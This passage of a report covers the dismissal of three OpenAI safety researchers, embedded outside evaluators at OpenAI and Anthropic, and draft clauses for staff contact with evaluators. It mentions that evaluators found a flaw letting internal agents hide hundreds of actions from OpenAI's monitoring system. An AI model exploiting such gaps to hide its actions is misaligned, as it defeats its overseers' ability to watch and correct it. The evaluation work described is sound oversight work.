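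The laws also restrict whom staff can tell. Section 1107.1 does not list journalists, researchers at other companies or independent safety organisations among the protected recipients. Congress could add approved evaluators to the list, but someone would have to decide which organisations qualify, and a careless choice would give access to trade secrets to groups that only claim to work on safety. For now, an employee who talks to an outside evaluator mostly relies on the employer's permission.

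### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni tested whether models behaved as their developers intended and was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot monitor.

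*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

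In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies, the researchers denied leaking to The Information and said the article had damaged their own work. They gave a separate account for each person:

- Korbak had made "every effort" to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contact, which the company was still developing during the Hugging Face investigation.
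- Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

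They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October. Their full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The leaders denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns, said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed that the whole industry must commit to keeping models monitorable. They also said they generally kept employment matters private and did not think a public argument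 would settle anything.

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

#### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that outside contact contributed to at least some of the dismissals, and that Wang had access to an executive's email. OpenAI told the Journal that Signal was not an approved app but its use was not the only reason. Korbak did not deny using it and called disappearing messages a basic security practice.

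OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the researchers shared confidential information. All three told the Journal they never had, and Greenblatt denied giving any to The Information. They also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said they were, while the researchers said nobody had explained in writing what they had mishandled. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether there was a further breach or whether the researchers had heard about it.

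Both sides' accounts leave questions unanswered. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. It is unclear what the company did object to. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he then shared a proposal with company secrets removed. He and OpenAI may have understood differently whether that permission covered sending a document. Disappearing messages make such disputes harder to resolve because the deleted messages could have cleared the researchers or supported the company.

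The motive is disputed as well. Balesni at first wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. After the Journal's report, he said that part of him hoped it was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition to slow AI development, so public advocacy alone probably doesn't explain why the company chose these three. Unlike most signatories, Korbak and Balesni worked closely with outsiders. Talking to outside experts was part of their safety work, so they and OpenAI could sincerely disagree about whether the company punished them for that work or for a breach of secrecy.

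#### Why the reason may not matter to colleagues

An employee who does not know which act her colleagues were fired for has reason to hesitate before calling an evaluator, even if she does not believe that OpenAI retaliated. If ten kinds of outside contact seemed normal in August and one of them is now a reason for dismissal, she will avoid all ten until she learns which one. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, but the reaction he describes would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

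Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued soon after the dismissals that they would discourage staff from speaking, whatever had happened. He accepted that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons for withholding details, but he also suggested that it might be worried the details would make it look worse. This had happened after it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and he made this public. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

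A company cannot promise that safety researchers will never lose their jobs. If it ignored a real leak by one of them, executives would tell safety staff and evaluators less in future. But it can give an accused researcher the allegation in writing, hear the reply before deciding, and let someone independent of management examine the evidence. The reviewer could then tell staff whether the decision was justified without revealing the confidential information. OpenAI did not publicly offer such a review, so staff had to choose whether to believe their employer or three colleagues.

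### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can hear about a problem from staff and then check it against the company's records, without staff having to go to a regulator or the press. Earlier outside evaluators mostly tested a model, had little contact with the people who built it, and had less freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

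From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test a closer arrangement. The researchers examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that stayed on the premises. They found flaws in the monitoring system, including one that let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

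OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the evaluators, unlike in some earlier work, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Readers therefore could not tell whether the summary left out a minor technical detail or a serious weakness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had handled this better by stating that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

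#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR was getting "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to account publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished information and publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what the company's own risk teams have. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of information it removed and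 whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Only METR has this level of access so far. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

The restriction on architecture applies to conversations as well as publications. The Journal reported that Anthropic told employees not to share model architectures with METR because of the high risk of leaks. Architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets. But a new architecture could also make a model's reasoning impossible to monitor, which is the danger Balesni wanted companies to rule out. METR could still test how well monitoring works on a finished model, but it would be less able to warn anyone while engineers were choosing the design.

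Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but those inspectors have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. An assessor should also ask whether METR may keep an employee's name from the company, since people who want to report a manager will need to know this.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators. Each has a defined task. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment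 Pilot with OpenAI*.

Assessors at OpenAI have much less freedom to talk to staff. Under the terms Apollo published, OpenAI approves certain employees for contact in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get a statement from the company about things they learn informally. It expects the relationships to deepen over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

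Pre-approval may work for a study of test quality, where assessors mainly need to speak to the people who ran the tests. It is a poor way to find dissent, because an unapproved employee who wants to contradict the official position must first let the company know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors. He concluded that the programme plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord of September but not Altman's stronger promise.

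Companies have reasons to be careful about outside contact. Reuters reported that they worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR listed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. To limit such risks, METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive material to a small internal group. These precautions protect a company better than a rule that makes staff afraid to talk, because someone who intends to leak will ignore the rule.

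### Clauses for a rule on outside contact

A company can write a rule that protects both its secrets and its staff. The draft below is a starting point, and a lawyer should check it against local law. The company has to fill in the names of organisations and apps, and update them when they change.

| Subject | Draft clause | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved partners | "You may discuss safety with the organisations on this list without asking first." | Staff have to guess which contacts are acceptable |
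| Information | "You may share safety test results, incidents and your own opinions with them. Ask before sharing designs. Never share model weights, passwords, customer data or legal advice." | A ban on sharing "sensitive information" can cover almost anything |
| Designs that affect safety | "If a design could weaken monitoring, you may tell an embedded evaluator so and describe the effect." | Secrecy about architecture can hide a danger |
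| Messages | "Use these apps for outside contact, and do not set messages to disappear." | Nobody can later establish what someone shared |
| Doubtful cases | "The outside-contact officer will answer you in writing within one working day. We will not discipline you for following the answer." | People remember spoken permission differently |
| Private conversations | "Any employee may speak to an embedded evaluator alone. Neither of you has to tell the company." | Staff must reveal themselves before they can object |
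| Legal rights | "No contract or share plan stops you from reporting to the authorities, or from making truthful criticism that reveals no secrets, during or after your employment." | Exit agreements and threats to equity |
| Mistakes | "If you disclose or open something by accident and report it within a day, we will not dismiss you for it." | Staff hide errors |
| New rules | "A new restriction applies only to what you do after we announce it." | Conduct that was normal last month becomes a reason for dismissal |
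| Discipline | "You will receive any allegation in writing and can answer it before we decide. If you raised a safety concern in the past year, a reviewer from outside management will examine the evidence first." | Colleagues cannot tell a leak inquiry from retaliation |
| Publication | "Evaluators may state what kind of information we removed from a report and whether it affects their conclusions." | Readers cannot judge how much a summary leaves out |

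Under these clauses, if Balesni's proposal mentioned designs, he would have needed a written answer before sending it to Greenblatt. Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal. Wang's prompt report would have protected her if her account is right. OpenAI could still have dismissed any of them for leaking Astra's design, but only after showing the evidence to someone who did not work for its managers.
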